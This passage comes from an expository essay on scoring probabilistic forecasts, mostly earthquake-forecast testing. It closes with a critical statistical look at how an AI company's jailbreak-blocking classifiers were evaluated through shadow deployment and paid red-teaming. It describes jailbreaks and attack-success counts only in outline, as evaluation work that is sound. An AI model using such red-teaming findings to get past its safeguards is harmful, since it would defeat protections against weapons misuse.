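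A simple remedy is to mix each forecast with a little of the reference forecast, for instance 99% model and 1% uniform. The mixture then gives every offender at least a hundredth of the uniform probability, so it can't lose more than about 4.6 nats to the uniform forecast on any offender. The company has to choose the mixture before the test, because afterwards it would know which zeros had been mistakes.

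### Consistency tests

Seismologists usually divide a region into cells and forecast the expected number of earthquakes in each. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international project, tests whether the earthquakes that occurred could plausibly have come from a given forecast. *pyCSEP* (Savran, Bayona and colleagues, 2022) describes the software for these *consistency tests*. Forecasts from a misuse detector can be divided in the same way, with each account as a cell.

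Let *λ* be the expected number of events in a cell and *n* the number that happened, with totals *Λ* and *N* over all cells. The traditional tests assume that the counts are independent and that each follows a *Poisson distribution*, which describes counts of events that don't influence one another.

The *number test* looks only at the total. Under the Poisson assumption,

probability of exactly *m* events = e^(−*Λ*) × *Λ*^*m* / *m*!

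The evaluator adds up these probabilities to find the chance of *N* or more events and the chance of *N* or fewer. If either is below 2.5%, the forecast fails. A forecast of 100 events passes if between 81 and 120 happen.

The *likelihood test* uses every cell. It starts from

*L* = the sum, over all cells, of *n* × ln *λ* − *λ* − ln(*n*!)

which is high when events happen where the forecast expected them. A computer then generates thousands of imaginary catalogues from the forecast and calculates *L* for each. If hardly any of them score as low as the real catalogue, what happened was too surprising for the forecast to be right.

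The *spatial test* uses the same method to check only the locations. The evaluator rescales the forecast to match the observed total and gives every imaginary catalogue exactly *N* events. For a misuse detector, this tests whether it assigned the high risks to the right accounts. A similar test, the magnitude test, checks earthquake sizes, and a company could adapt it to the severity of offenses.

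Passing these tests is weak evidence of skill. If 40 of the 100 offenders are in the model's high-risk group, rather than the 50 it implied, the model fails the spatial test at the usual 5% level, because an imaginary catalogue would score as badly only 2.8% of the time. The uniform forecast can't fail this test, because it makes every choice of 100 offenders equally likely, so no outcome is more surprising than any other.

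Bray and Schoenberg (2013) report in *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* that, of five models in a Californian experiment, the one with the highest likelihood also had the worst result on the likelihood test. The results can't rank the models because each model is tested against a different null hypothesis, namely that the model itself is correct. Savran and colleagues say that in practice they use the tests diagnostically, to show how far a forecast and the data disagree.

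When there are few events, almost any forecast passes the number test. A forecast of two events is compatible with an observed count anywhere from zero to five. *Forecasting the rates of future aftershocks of all generations is essential* (2019) found that forecasts of Californian earthquakes above magnitude 4.95 nearly always passed the test, and attributed this to the small number of earthquakes in each test period.

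### Information gain per event

To compare two forecasts directly, seismologists calculate the *information gain* per event of forecast A over forecast B:

gain = (the sum, over all events, of ln(*λ* from A / *λ* from B) − (*Λ* from A − *Λ* from B)) / *N*

The part of the score that uses the totals stops a forecaster from scoring better simply by raising every risk. Doubling every risk in the uniform forecast would gain 0.69 nats for each of the 100 offenders but lose 1 nat per offender because the predicted total would be 200. The net loss would be 0.31 nats per offender.

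The model and the uniform forecast both expect 100 offenders, so the totals cancel. Each offender in the high-risk group earns the model ln(0.001/0.0001), or 2.30 nats. Each offender elsewhere costs it 0.64 nats, because the model gave those accounts only 53% of the uniform probability. If 40 offenders are in the high-risk group, then

gain = (40 × 2.30 − 60 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.54 nats per event

On a geometric average, the model gave the accounts that offended 1.7 times the probability that the uniform forecast did.

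| Offenders in the high-risk group, out of 100 | Gain over the uniform forecast, in nats per event |
| --- | --- |
| 50, as the model predicted | 0.83 |
| 40 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.01 |
| 10 | −0.35 |
| 5, as random selection would give on average | −0.49 |

With ten offenders in the group, the model found twice as many as random selection would, so its ranking contained some information. The gain is still negative because its probabilities were so exaggerated that giving everyone the base rate would have scored better. Lowering the group's risk to one in 5,000 and raising everyone else's to match would produce a gain of 0.02 nats. That correction uses the outcomes, so the company would have to test it on new events.

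The choice of reference matters as much here as it did for alarms. Suppose a rule based on past warnings assigns the same 50,000 accounts a risk of one in 1,000 and everyone else a risk of one in 19,000. Every ratio in the formula is then 1, so the model's gain over that rule is zero, whether the group contains 40 offenders or ten.

### Allowing for clusters

An evaluator also needs to check whether a gain could be due to luck. If the 100 offenders acted independently, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.82 nats around the gain of 0.54, so the model probably beats the uniform forecast. Clustering weakens this evidence, as it did for the binomial test. If the offenders belong to 25 fraud rings of four accounts, and each ring is entirely inside or outside the high-risk group, the interval widens to −0.07 to 1.14 nats, which includes zero.

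Brehmer and colleagues found a related fault in CSEP's standard test of information gain, the *T-test*. It estimates the variance incorrectly, so its p-values, which are supposed to show how easily luck could explain a difference, are unreliable. They recommend the Diebold–Mariano test, which uses the daily difference between two forecasts' total scores and allows for the similarity of nearby days. In their Italian data, the forecasts overlapped, so one earthquake could count in seven of them. One model gained 0.25 nats per earthquake over another, but the Diebold–Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

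Clustering also makes totals vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution. Because earthquakes trigger one another, a year may have very few or a great many. *Earthquake Number Forecasts Testing* (2016) rejected the Poisson distribution for most subdivisions of two global catalogues. A common alternative is the *negative binomial distribution*, which has a larger variance. *Statistical Distributions of Earthquake Numbers* (2009) notes that this distribution can arise mathematically when events trigger further events.

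The fraud rings would have the same effect. If about 25 rings are active in a typical year but the number of rings varies at random, the number of offenders will usually be between 64 and 140. A company that applied the Poisson version of the number test would reject a sound forecast of 100 whenever more than 120 accounts offended.

Seismologists have addressed this in several ways. *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009) replaced the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial in the number test and adjusted the likelihood test so that it no longer depends on the total number of earthquakes. Stockman and colleagues have each model simulate many complete catalogues, including aftershocks, and compare the real total with the simulated totals. This method needs no formula for the distribution, but the model must be able to simulate clusters.

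Seismologists derived information gain from the Poisson distribution, but Brehmer and colleagues show that it is a valid way to compare forecasts of the expected number of events, whatever distribution the events follow. Clustering makes the gain more uncertain but doesn't invalidate the comparison.

Even without clustering, telling forecasts apart can take many events. Serafini and colleagues consider 10,000 cells, each with a true risk of one in 1,000, so about ten will have an event. One forecaster states the true risk and another states a third of it. The evaluator picks a winner only if the confidence interval for the difference between their scores excludes zero. The evaluator would pick the correct forecaster only 30% of the time with the log score and 21% of the time with the Brier score. With the log score, nearly all the other cases would end without a verdict.

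### The gambling score

CSEP experiments have also ranked forecasts by the *parimutuel gambling score*, which takes its name from racetrack betting. In each cell, every forecaster stakes one unit, split between "event" and "no event" according to the stated probability. The forecasters then share the whole pot in proportion to what they staked on the actual outcome. If *a* is the average of all the stated probabilities, a forecaster who stated *p* wins

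*p*/*a* − 1 if the event happens, and (1 − *p*)/(1 − *a*) − 1 if it doesn't

with negative numbers meaning a loss. The score appealed to seismologists because it didn't need a separate reference model and it allowed forecasters to sit out any cell.

Serafini and colleagues proved that the score is proper only when exactly two forecasters compete directly. It is improper with three or more, and also when an evaluator plays each forecaster against the same reference and then compares their winnings. If the true probability is *q*, the expected winnings are

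(*p* − *a*)(*q* − *a*) / (*a*(1 − *a*))

When the average is higher than the truth, the second bracket is negative, so a forecaster can expect to win more by stating a risk below the true one. Suppose the true risk is one in 1,000 and the reference is four in 1,000. A forecaster who states the true risk expects to win 0.00090 units per cell, but one who states zero expects to win 0.00100.

With the 10,000 cells described above and a reference of five in 1,000, the evaluator would have a 33% chance of picking the forecaster who understated the risk and almost no chance of picking the truthful one. When the average is too low, the bias instead favors forecasts that are too high. A forecaster's score also depends on who else is competing, so adding a third entrant can change the ranking of the other two.

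Serafini and colleagues advise against using the score to compare more than two forecasts. The same warning would apply to a company choosing among several suppliers' misuse detectors. If most of the detectors exaggerated the danger, the score would favor one that underestimated it, and the company might not notice until that detector missed serious misuse.

### What the probabilities mean

The US Geological Survey estimated the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area before 2030 at 0.7, plus or minus 0.1. In *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?* (2009), the statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark asked what that estimate could mean and concluded that the standard interpretations of probability don't apply to it.

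Stark (2022) discusses the difficulty at more length in *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain*. An earthquake fault has no symmetry like that of a die, which lets us call each face equally likely. Nor can anyone rerun the next 50 years, the way we can define a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it repeatedly. We can treat a probability as a degree of belief, but then it describes the forecaster's mind and not the fault.

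Stark also objects to turning rates into probabilities. Suppose one person in a group of 100 will die next year. Each person has a 1% chance of dying only if the one who dies is selected at random, such as by drawing lots. If someone plans to shoot the tallest person, the selection isn't random, and the 1% is a rate but not a probability.

He compares earthquakes to terrorist bombings. Some places are easier targets than others, but terrorists don't choose where to strike at random. He allows that the police might still find an invented probability model useful, but says bombings are too rare to test it meaningfully. The same doubt applies to the claim that a particular user has a one in 1,000 chance of attacking someone. That figure is at best the rate for some group of similar users, and choosing a different group would give a different figure.

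Gertsik and colleagues, by contrast, argue that it is reasonable to treat earthquakes as random, because differences in rock strength too small to measure determine whether a rupture stops or grows into a great earthquake. Stark would call that a modeling assumption. But he doesn't reject every use of such models, and he describes an approach that treats a probability model as an "empirical commitment", a set of predictions that people can check against future data.

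Comparative scores do not require any account to have a true probability of offending. To calculate an information gain, an evaluator needs only the probabilities that two forecasters stated beforehand and a record of what happened. If 40 of the 100 offenders were among the 5% of accounts that the model singled out, the model did better than a forecast that gave every account the same probability. Calibration can also be a claim about a group, such as that roughly 50 of these 50,000 accounts will offend, without being a claim about any one account.

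This reply works for choosing between detectors, but it doesn't justify everything a company might do with a risk score. The gain was measured over one test period, and expecting a similar gain next year assumes that next year's users will behave like this year's. A threshold for calling the police also depends on the stated risk being accurate, and a model can score better than every other model while overstating that risk fivefold. The reply also doesn't help much with the rarest events. If the platform had only two attacks in a year, moving one attacker from the high-risk group to the other group would lower the model's average gain by about 1.5 nats, nearly three times the 0.54 nats it gained in the fraud example.

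## Forecasts registered before the event in seismology

Even a well-chosen score can't show foresight if the forecaster already knew the outcomes when designing the forecast. Suppose a researcher suspects that a lull in small earthquakes tends to come before a large one. She tests 20 versions of this idea on 30 years of records, combining five thresholds for the depth of the lull with four alarm lengths. If the idea is worthless, each version still has a 5% chance of passing a standard significance test by luck. If the versions are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95^20).

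In practice the versions would overlap, which lowers that figure, but she can also choose the region, the starting year and the smallest earthquake that counts. She may do all this honestly, for example by seeing one version narrowly fail and then thinking of a good physical reason to lengthen the alarm. The version she publishes would have only a 5% chance of passing again on future earthquakes.

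Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026) note in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* that the many peer-reviewed studies reporting warning signals before large earthquakes rely heavily on looking back at known events.

### Three kinds of test

*Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California* (Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of test. A *retrospective test* uses earthquakes that have already happened, possibly including those the modelers used to build the forecast. It is a basic check, since a forecast that can't fit its own data is probably flawed. In a *pseudo-prospective test*, the modelers build the forecast using only data from before a chosen date, then score it on later earthquakes that they already know about. In a *prospective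 test*, or forward test, they finish the forecast before the earthquakes happen and can't change it afterwards.

A pseudo-prospective test keeps later data out of the model, but the modeler's knowledge of later events can still influence the model's design. Someone who builds a model of Japanese earthquakes today from data up to 2010 knows that a magnitude 9 earthquake struck in 2011, and will probably make sure the model allows for one.

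The same period can be a forward test for one model and not for another. Strader and colleagues scored two sets of Californian forecasts against earthquakes from 2006 to 2010. Researchers submitted the first set before 2006, but the US Geological Survey (USGS) developed the second during those years. Only the next five years, 2011 to 2015, were a forward test of both.

Some tests let the model train on later data, a flaw that machine-learning researchers call *data leakage*. The Japanese data, whose test set left out the Tohoku earthquake, were also split into alternating training and test periods. As Stockman and colleagues point out, a network could then train on the weeks just after a test period. If those weeks are full of aftershocks, the network can learn that a large earthquake came shortly before, and then appear to forecast it.

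### The Parkfield forecast

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The average gap was 22 years, which put the next one around 1988. In 1985 the seismologists Bakun and Lindh forecast with 95% confidence that an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 to 6 would strike there before 1993. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993), this was the first prediction that the national evaluation council had approved. It also helped persuade researchers to install a large array of instruments there.

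The actual gaps between earthquakes were not very regular, at 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. CISN, the California Integrated Seismic Network, explains that Bakun and Lindh assumed a smaller earthquake nearby had set off the 1934 earthquake early, and that the 1966 earthquake had put the series back on schedule. Moving the 1934 earthquake to 1944 changes the gaps to 24, 20, 21, 22 and 22 years. Their standard deviation falls from about seven years to 1.5, and a narrow forecast looks safe. The assumption was physically plausible, but Bakun and Lindh made it after seeing the dates.

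No such earthquake came until September 2004. In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan (2006) argue against counting the forecast as right but late. They say that the 2004 earthquake differed in character from the predicted one, that the prediction was too vague in several respects, and that a simple null hypothesis would have led people to expect such an earthquake anyway.

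A rough calculation supports their last point. If these earthquakes strike at random, once every 22 years on average, the chance of at least one between the start of 1985 and September 2004 is about 59%. The chance of no earthquake from the start of 1985 until 1993 is 70%, whereas Bakun and Lindh put it at 5%. One failed forecast can't settle whether Parkfield earthquakes are regular, but this failure was 14 times as likely under the random model as under Bakun and Lindh's.

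The instruments recorded the 2004 earthquake in great detail. Bakun, whose own forecast had failed, reported with Aagaard and colleagues in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2005) that they had found no obvious precursors. They concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still out of reach.

Seismologists have had more trouble judging a 30-year forecast that a Californian working group issued in 1988, because nobody had agreed on how to score it. David Jackson tried to score it as the 30 years were ending, and Michael and Werner (2018) summarize his attempt in *Preface to the Focus Section on the Collaboratory*. The forecast covered 16 fault segments, and only the 2004 Parkfield earthquake clearly belonged to one of them. The 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake might count too, but seismologists aren't sure that it struck on the San Andreas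 fault. The forecast passes a test of the total number of earthquakes only if Loma Prieta counts, and a simpler model with constant risk did better. Jackson conceded that this was not a true forward test, since he had to choose the scoring himself.

### The first competition

The *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models* (RELM) project aimed to avoid such arguments. In *Implications of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models test of earthquake forecasts*, Sachs, Lee and colleagues call it the first competitive comparison of prospective earthquake forecasts. The test ran from January 1, 2006 to December 31, 2010.

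The organizers divided California and its surroundings into 7,682 cells, each a tenth of a degree on a side. Entrants had to state how many earthquakes they expected in each cell over the five years, for each 0.1-unit range of magnitude from 4.95 upwards. The participants agreed beforehand on the earthquake catalogue, the tests, the 5% significance level and the method for removing aftershocks. Entrants submitted 19 forecasts, 13 for main shocks only and six for all earthquakes. Most extrapolated from past earthquakes, but others relied on the slow deformation of the ground or on how fast faults slip.

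The rules also covered mistakes. One team found errors in its forecast and submitted a corrected version in November 2006. The organizers kept the faulty forecast in the competition and started a new group for the corrected one, which they scored only on later earthquakes.

That decision happened to show how unstable the early results were. By the middle of 2008, 12 earthquakes had struck, nine of them main shocks. Five of the 12 main-shock forecasts in the original group had failed because they predicted too many earthquakes, but only two had failed in the new group, which excluded the first ten months or so. Modelers could also leave out areas that their method didn't cover, and eight of the 12 forecasts were tested against only two earthquakes each.

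The same forecast, HKJ, led both groups. It is named after Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson. It spreads each past earthquake of magnitude 2 or more over the surrounding area, on the assumption that larger earthquakes will strike where small ones have been common. In one-to-one comparisons, it beat every other main-shock forecast still under consideration.

Strader and colleagues found that HKJ overestimated the number of earthquakes from 2011 to 2015, as did several other forecasts that had passed in the first five years. They also found that HKJ still outperformed both USGS models.

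Hybrid models built from HKJ are a good example of how tests on past data can overstate a forecast's skill. Researchers combined HKJ with other forecasts to make 16 hybrids, and some did significantly better than HKJ alone on past earthquakes. Other researchers then tested the hybrids on the 40 earthquakes that followed between 2011 and 2020. According to Bayona and colleagues, combined long-term models did worse than the models they came from in forward tests in California, and HKJ has outperformed its long-term rivals over 15 years.

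### Sealing the code as well as the forecast

A five-year forecast can be submitted as a file of numbers, but an aftershock forecast has to change every day, and modelers who update it by hand could adjust it as they go. CSEP, the international forecast-testing project that took over the RELM experiment, therefore asked modelers to submit their programs.

*A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked in California. Nine research groups from five countries or regions submitted code. Staff at a testing center installed it, checked that it was stable and ran it every day without the modelers. Each forecast started at midnight, covered 24 hours and used only earthquakes that had already happened. All the programs received the same catalogue, and nobody updated the models' parameters during the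 test.

Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018) report in *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* that CSEP, which started in California in 2007, grew to four testing centers on four continents. Michael and Werner write that by 2018 these centers were evaluating over 400 models and model versions. The centers also keep the original earthquake data from each experiment so that anyone can rerun the experiment later.

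### Ten years of next-day forecasts

Bayona and colleagues published the main Californian results in August 2026. Between August 2007 and August 2018, 27 models produced 51,625 next-day forecasts, and 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more occurred. The main analysis covers 21 of the models, because the other six forecast only larger earthquakes.

Many of the 21 were versions of ETAS, the clustering model described earlier. Others were versions of STEP (Short-Term Earthquake Probability), which starts from a long-term map, raises the forecast near recent earthquakes, and adjusts to each aftershock sequence as data arrive. The rest used other methods or combined several models.

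| What the test checked | Models that passed, out of 21 |
| --- | --- |
| Total number of earthquakes, assuming a Poisson distribution | 2 |
| Total number, assuming a negative binomial distribution | 20 |
| Locations | 15 |
| Magnitudes, by the stricter of two tests | 20 |

The first two rows apply different tests to the same forecasts. One ETAS model forecast 678 earthquakes, 17% more than the 579 that occurred. It fails the Poisson test but passes the negative binomial test, which allows for clustering. The second test is lenient, however, as it also passed a model that overestimated the total by about 44%.

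Bayona and colleagues report in their abstract that about 95% of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes. The abstract of the preprint, *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, put the share at about one-quarter. Both versions describe the same experiment with the same 597 earthquakes, so the difference must come from the analysis. Registering forecasts in advance doesn't prevent this unless researchers also choose in advance which test will provide the main result.

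The location test distinguished the models better. An early ETAS model spread its forecasts too widely, while STEP concentrated them in too few cells. A later version of that ETAS model did significantly better from 2013 to 2016. It differed only in using finer smoothing, so the researchers could attribute the improvement to that change.

Kagan and Jackson's model was the only one to fail even the lenient number test, because it greatly underestimated the number of earthquakes. Kagan and Jackson had also helped create HKJ and had been among the sternest critics of the VAN predictions. The forecast files for a related model of larger earthquakes implied a rate over 4,000 times the one its creators had reported. A forward test also tests the software that produces the forecasts, and Bayona and colleagues recommend reviewing the code for both models.

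### How far the best models beat the reference

Bayona and colleagues used a version of HKJ as the reference. It assigns each place the same risk every day, so the comparison measures how much a model gains by updating its forecast. They calculated the information gain per cell in which an earthquake struck, separately for six periods because the set of models changed during the test.

| Period | Earthquakes | Best model | Gain over HKJ, in nats | Approximate ratio of probabilities |
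| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2007 to January 2009 | 69 | STEP | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| January 2009 to September 2010 | 214 | STEP and an ETAS model, tied | 5.85 | 350 |
| September 2010 to July 2012 | 72, in a smaller region | A new version of STEP | 2.12 | 8 |
| July to October 2012 | 27 | STEP | 0.81 | 2 |
| January 2013 to July 2016 | 131 | An average of ETAS and another model | 4.16 | 64 |
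| October 2016 to August 2018 | 38 | A newer ETAS model | 1.91 | 7 |

The last column gives the gain as a ratio. In 2009 and 2010, the best models gave the cells where earthquakes struck roughly 350 times the probability that HKJ did, on a geometric average. That period included the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake and its many aftershocks. The gain was smallest, and not statistically significant, in the summer and fall of 2012, when a swarm of earthquakes without a single dominant shock struck near Brawley.

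The models were much better at forecasting aftershocks than the large earthquakes that precede them. On the days when the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake and three other major sequences began, every available model forecast too few earthquakes. After El Mayor–Cucapah, an ETAS model and STEP took two days to match the daily count. These forecasts are useful to emergency services, but a new method that claims to do more than predict aftershocks should have to beat ETAS and not just a fixed map.

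*Evaluation of ETAS and STEP Forecasting Models for California Seismicity* found that the two models' next-day forecasts performed very similarly from 2013 to 2017, although earlier analyses had favored ETAS.

Researchers can also use the archive to test newer models against older ones. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2026), in *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts*, compared the 27 models with UCERF3-ETAS, which adds California's known faults to ETAS. It beat the older models in most periods, but during swarms it did no better than some of them, or did worse. Its advantage is less certain than it looks because, unlike the older models' forecasts, its forecasts were produced after the earthquakes.

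### Results from Italy and New Zealand

Italy began a similar ten-year experiment in 2010. Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy*, found that the best long-term models used more than a century of earthquake records and information about faults. The models' rankings stayed stable, which suggests that ten years were enough to separate good models from poor ones there. But no model adequately described how earthquakes cluster in space.

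Michael and Werner describe related Italian tests of forecasts covering shorter periods. Updating a forecast every three months added little to a fixed five-year forecast, but daily ETAS forecasts were useful. Combinations of several daily models did about as well as the best single model, and were a safer choice for someone who had to pick at the start.

A model that forecasts one earthquake sequence well may forecast the next one badly. Bayona and colleagues found that in New Zealand, ETAS matched the number of earthquakes in the six months after the 2010 Darfield earthquake, but both ETAS and STEP forecast significantly too many for three months after the 2016 Kaikōura earthquake.

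### A neural network with 13,451 parameters

In 2018 researchers at Harvard and Google published a neural network that forecast where aftershocks would strike. It used 12 measures of how a main shock had changed the stress in a small volume of rock to estimate the probability of any aftershocks there. The area under its ROC curve was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for a traditional stress calculation. The news section of *Nature* announced that artificial intelligence "nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks". Mignan's *Forecasting aftershocks* lists admiring coverage in several newspapers and magazines.

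Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, repeated the test with a far simpler model. The network had 13,451 adjustable parameters. Their logistic regression used one measure of stress and two parameters, and it also scored 0.85. They then dropped the stress calculations and used only the distance from the fault rupture and the average slip of the main shock, both in meters:

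*s* = 10.18 − 2.32 × log₁₀(distance) + 1.16 × log₁₀(slip)

probability of aftershocks = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

This model has three parameters and scored 0.86. For a main shock with one meter of slip, it gives a probability of about 71% at a location 10 kilometers away and about 33% at 50 kilometers.

Those probabilities are much too high. Both the network and the simple models learned from a sample balanced between locations with and without aftershocks, but locations with aftershocks are far rarer in reality. Only 5.4% of the locations they gave at least a 50% chance had aftershocks. The area under the curve doesn't measure whether probabilities are too high.

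Two of the network's creators, Phoebe DeVries and Brendan Meade, told another critic that they had wanted to learn something about where aftershocks strike and had succeeded (Synced, 2019). That is a fair defense of the project's aim, since their analysis did identify simple measures of stress that work better than the traditional one. But Mignan and Broccardo point out that some of the same researchers had already reported those measures in 2017, with the same score of about 0.85. The network did not make the forecast more accurate, and it had looked impressive because the researchers compared it with a weak baseline.

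### Neural networks against ETAS

Stockman and colleagues later found that none of five neural networks beat ETAS. Their comparison was fairer because it used ETAS, the strongest standard model, as the reference, and because every model was trained on earlier years and tested on later ones.

Three of the networks could be used to calculate a probability for each earthquake. They forecast when earthquakes would strike almost as well as ETAS, and sometimes slightly better, but they were consistently worse at forecasting where. The other two produced simulated catalogues, so Stockman and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each day and applied CSEP's tests. A perfect model would pass on about 95% of days. On the test of earthquake numbers across California, ETAS passed on 95.8% of days and the networks on 86.2% and 86.7%. In southern California, ETAS passed on 92.6% of days and the networks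 on 69.6% and 27.4%.

The networks did best in quiet periods and worst after large earthquakes. Stockman and colleagues suggest this is likely because, unlike ETAS, none of the networks used the magnitudes of past earthquakes, and some used only the last 20 events. The results therefore count against these designs but don't show that neural networks can't forecast earthquakes. The 2026 model by Xiong and colleagues, which feeds ETAS's output into a network, has since beaten ETAS at forecasting the timing of earthquakes.

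All of these comparisons used earthquakes that had already happened. None of the 27 models in the Californian forward test was a neural network, and Bayona and colleagues encourage seismologists to test neural networks prospectively.

### The price of waiting

Forward tests are slow, especially for the events that matter most. Michael and Werner note that only 14 earthquakes above magnitude 4.95 struck the Italian test area between 2009 and their 2018 article. In the Californian next-day experiment, the six models for larger earthquakes were tested on seven target events in one period and six in another. Seismologists can get more data by counting smaller earthquakes, but a model that forecasts magnitude 4 earthquakes well might not do the same for magnitude 7.

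The earthquake record is also imperfect. After a large earthquake, the shaking hides many smaller ones, so the catalogue may be incomplete just when forecasts matter most. Agencies also revise locations and magnitudes later. To allow for such errors, RELM's organizers made 1,000 copies of the catalogue with small random changes to each earthquake and checked how much the results varied. In New Zealand, differences in how magnitudes were calculated may have biased the parameters of the ETAS model that overestimated the Kaikōura aftershocks.

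A frozen model can also become outdated. The first ETAS model in the Californian test was still running in 2018 with parameters fitted to earthquakes from 1898 to 1984. Newer models generally did better than older ones, so by the end of the experiment seismologists would no longer have chosen to use some of the entries. Bayona and colleagues report in their supplementary material that the center retired the original STEP model because of a software licensing problem, and that system failures permanently destroyed some forecasts, especially after 2016.

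The analysis also took a long time. The last next-day forecasts date from August 2018, and the full results appeared eight years later. CSEP has since released software that lets other researchers rerun an entire experiment on their own computers. This may shorten that delay, but researchers will still have to wait for large earthquakes to occur.

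## How AI companies evaluate misuse classifiers

An AI company can run a new classifier on a huge number of real requests within weeks, whereas a seismologist may wait ten years for a few hundred earthquakes. Companies have so far made only partial use of this advantage. Their published evaluations typically report how often a classifier flags ordinary traffic or how well it withstands attacks staged for the test, neither of which shows how many of the flags were correct.

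### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic published one of the most detailed evaluations in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a system meant to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system is aimed at people who use *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the dangerous questions in a field. Anthropic trains the classifiers on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules.

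The system checks exchanges in two stages. First, a *linear probe* takes a weighted sum of the numbers Claude computes internally while writing an answer. This adds almost no computation, because Claude computes those numbers anyway. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from a small Claude model, reads the request and the answer together. The system then averages the two scores, weighting the probe's slightly more, and blocks the answer if the average is too high.

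For the earlier versions in the paper, the researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. This method sets the share of conversations refused, rather than how likely a request must be to cause harm before Claude refuses it. It makes comparisons between classifiers fair because each raises about the same number of alarms. But the same threshold gives a different refusal rate on a different population. Three systems with thresholds based on WildChat refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of Anthropic's own traffic.

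Anthropic tested the final system in a *shadow deployment*, which means running a detector on live traffic and recording its flags without acting on them. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the probe passed about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. So the second stage cleared more than 99% of the traffic it received from the probe.

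The researchers also paid outsiders to attack the system, a practice called *red-teaming*. In about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours, the attackers found one "high-risk vulnerability". An attack qualified only if it got answers to more than five of eight set questions and language models graded each of those answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

### What a flag rate of 0.05% can show

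The system wrongly flagged at most about 0.05% of harmless requests in the shadow deployment, and that assumes every flag was a mistake. A low false positive rate matters to a company whose customers are nearly all harmless.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries". Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. The two rates are almost equal if harmful requests are very rare, but the summary's wording implies that every refusal was a mistake.

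The flag rate sets an upper limit on the system's precision, but it isn't enough to calculate the precision itself. The system can't correctly flag more requests than are harmful, so its precision can't exceed the base rate divided by the flag rate. The table applies this limit to ten million requests, of which the system would flag 5,000.

| Harmful requests, as a share of all | Number in ten million | Most flags that could be right | False alarms, at least |
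| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in a million | 10 | One in 500 | 4,990 |
| One in 100,000 | 100 | One in 50 | 4,900 |
| One in 10,000 | 1,000 | One in five | 4,000 |
| One in 2,000 | 5,000 | All of them | 0 |

These are best cases because they assume the system catches every harmful request. Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate how common harmful requests are, so readers can't tell which row applies.

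Anthropic could estimate the system's precision with fairly little work by having reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged requests, mixed with unflagged ones so that they don't know which are which. If they judged 100 of the flagged requests harmful, precision would be about 10%, give or take two percentage points. At least one request in 20,000 would then be harmful, because the system catches that many. Recall would remain unknown. The best place to look for harmful requests the system missed would be the roughly 5.45% of traffic that the probe escalated and the second stage cleared, although an attack that fooled the probe wouldn't be there.

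The 0.05% is also a share of requests rather than of people. If refusals were random, a harmless user who sends 1,000 requests a year would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal. They probably aren't random, because in earlier tests the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than other classifiers did. A microbiology student might therefore be refused repeatedly while most users never notice the system.

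Anthropic's summary describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, which refused 0.38% of traffic. The paper reports a smaller drop. When the researchers ran their own version of the previous generation, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the final system refused about a third less. Two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. These systems ran at different times and guarded different Claude models, so some of the differences in refusal rates may come from differences in traffic.

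### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Cunningham and colleagues compare the systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
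| Final system, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but one vulnerability is very little evidence. If vulnerabilities turn up independently, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of all the others. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the previous generation, it would still have had at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. There is stronger evidence that the newer designs are better as a group. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and luck alone would produce a gap that favorable about 4% of the time.

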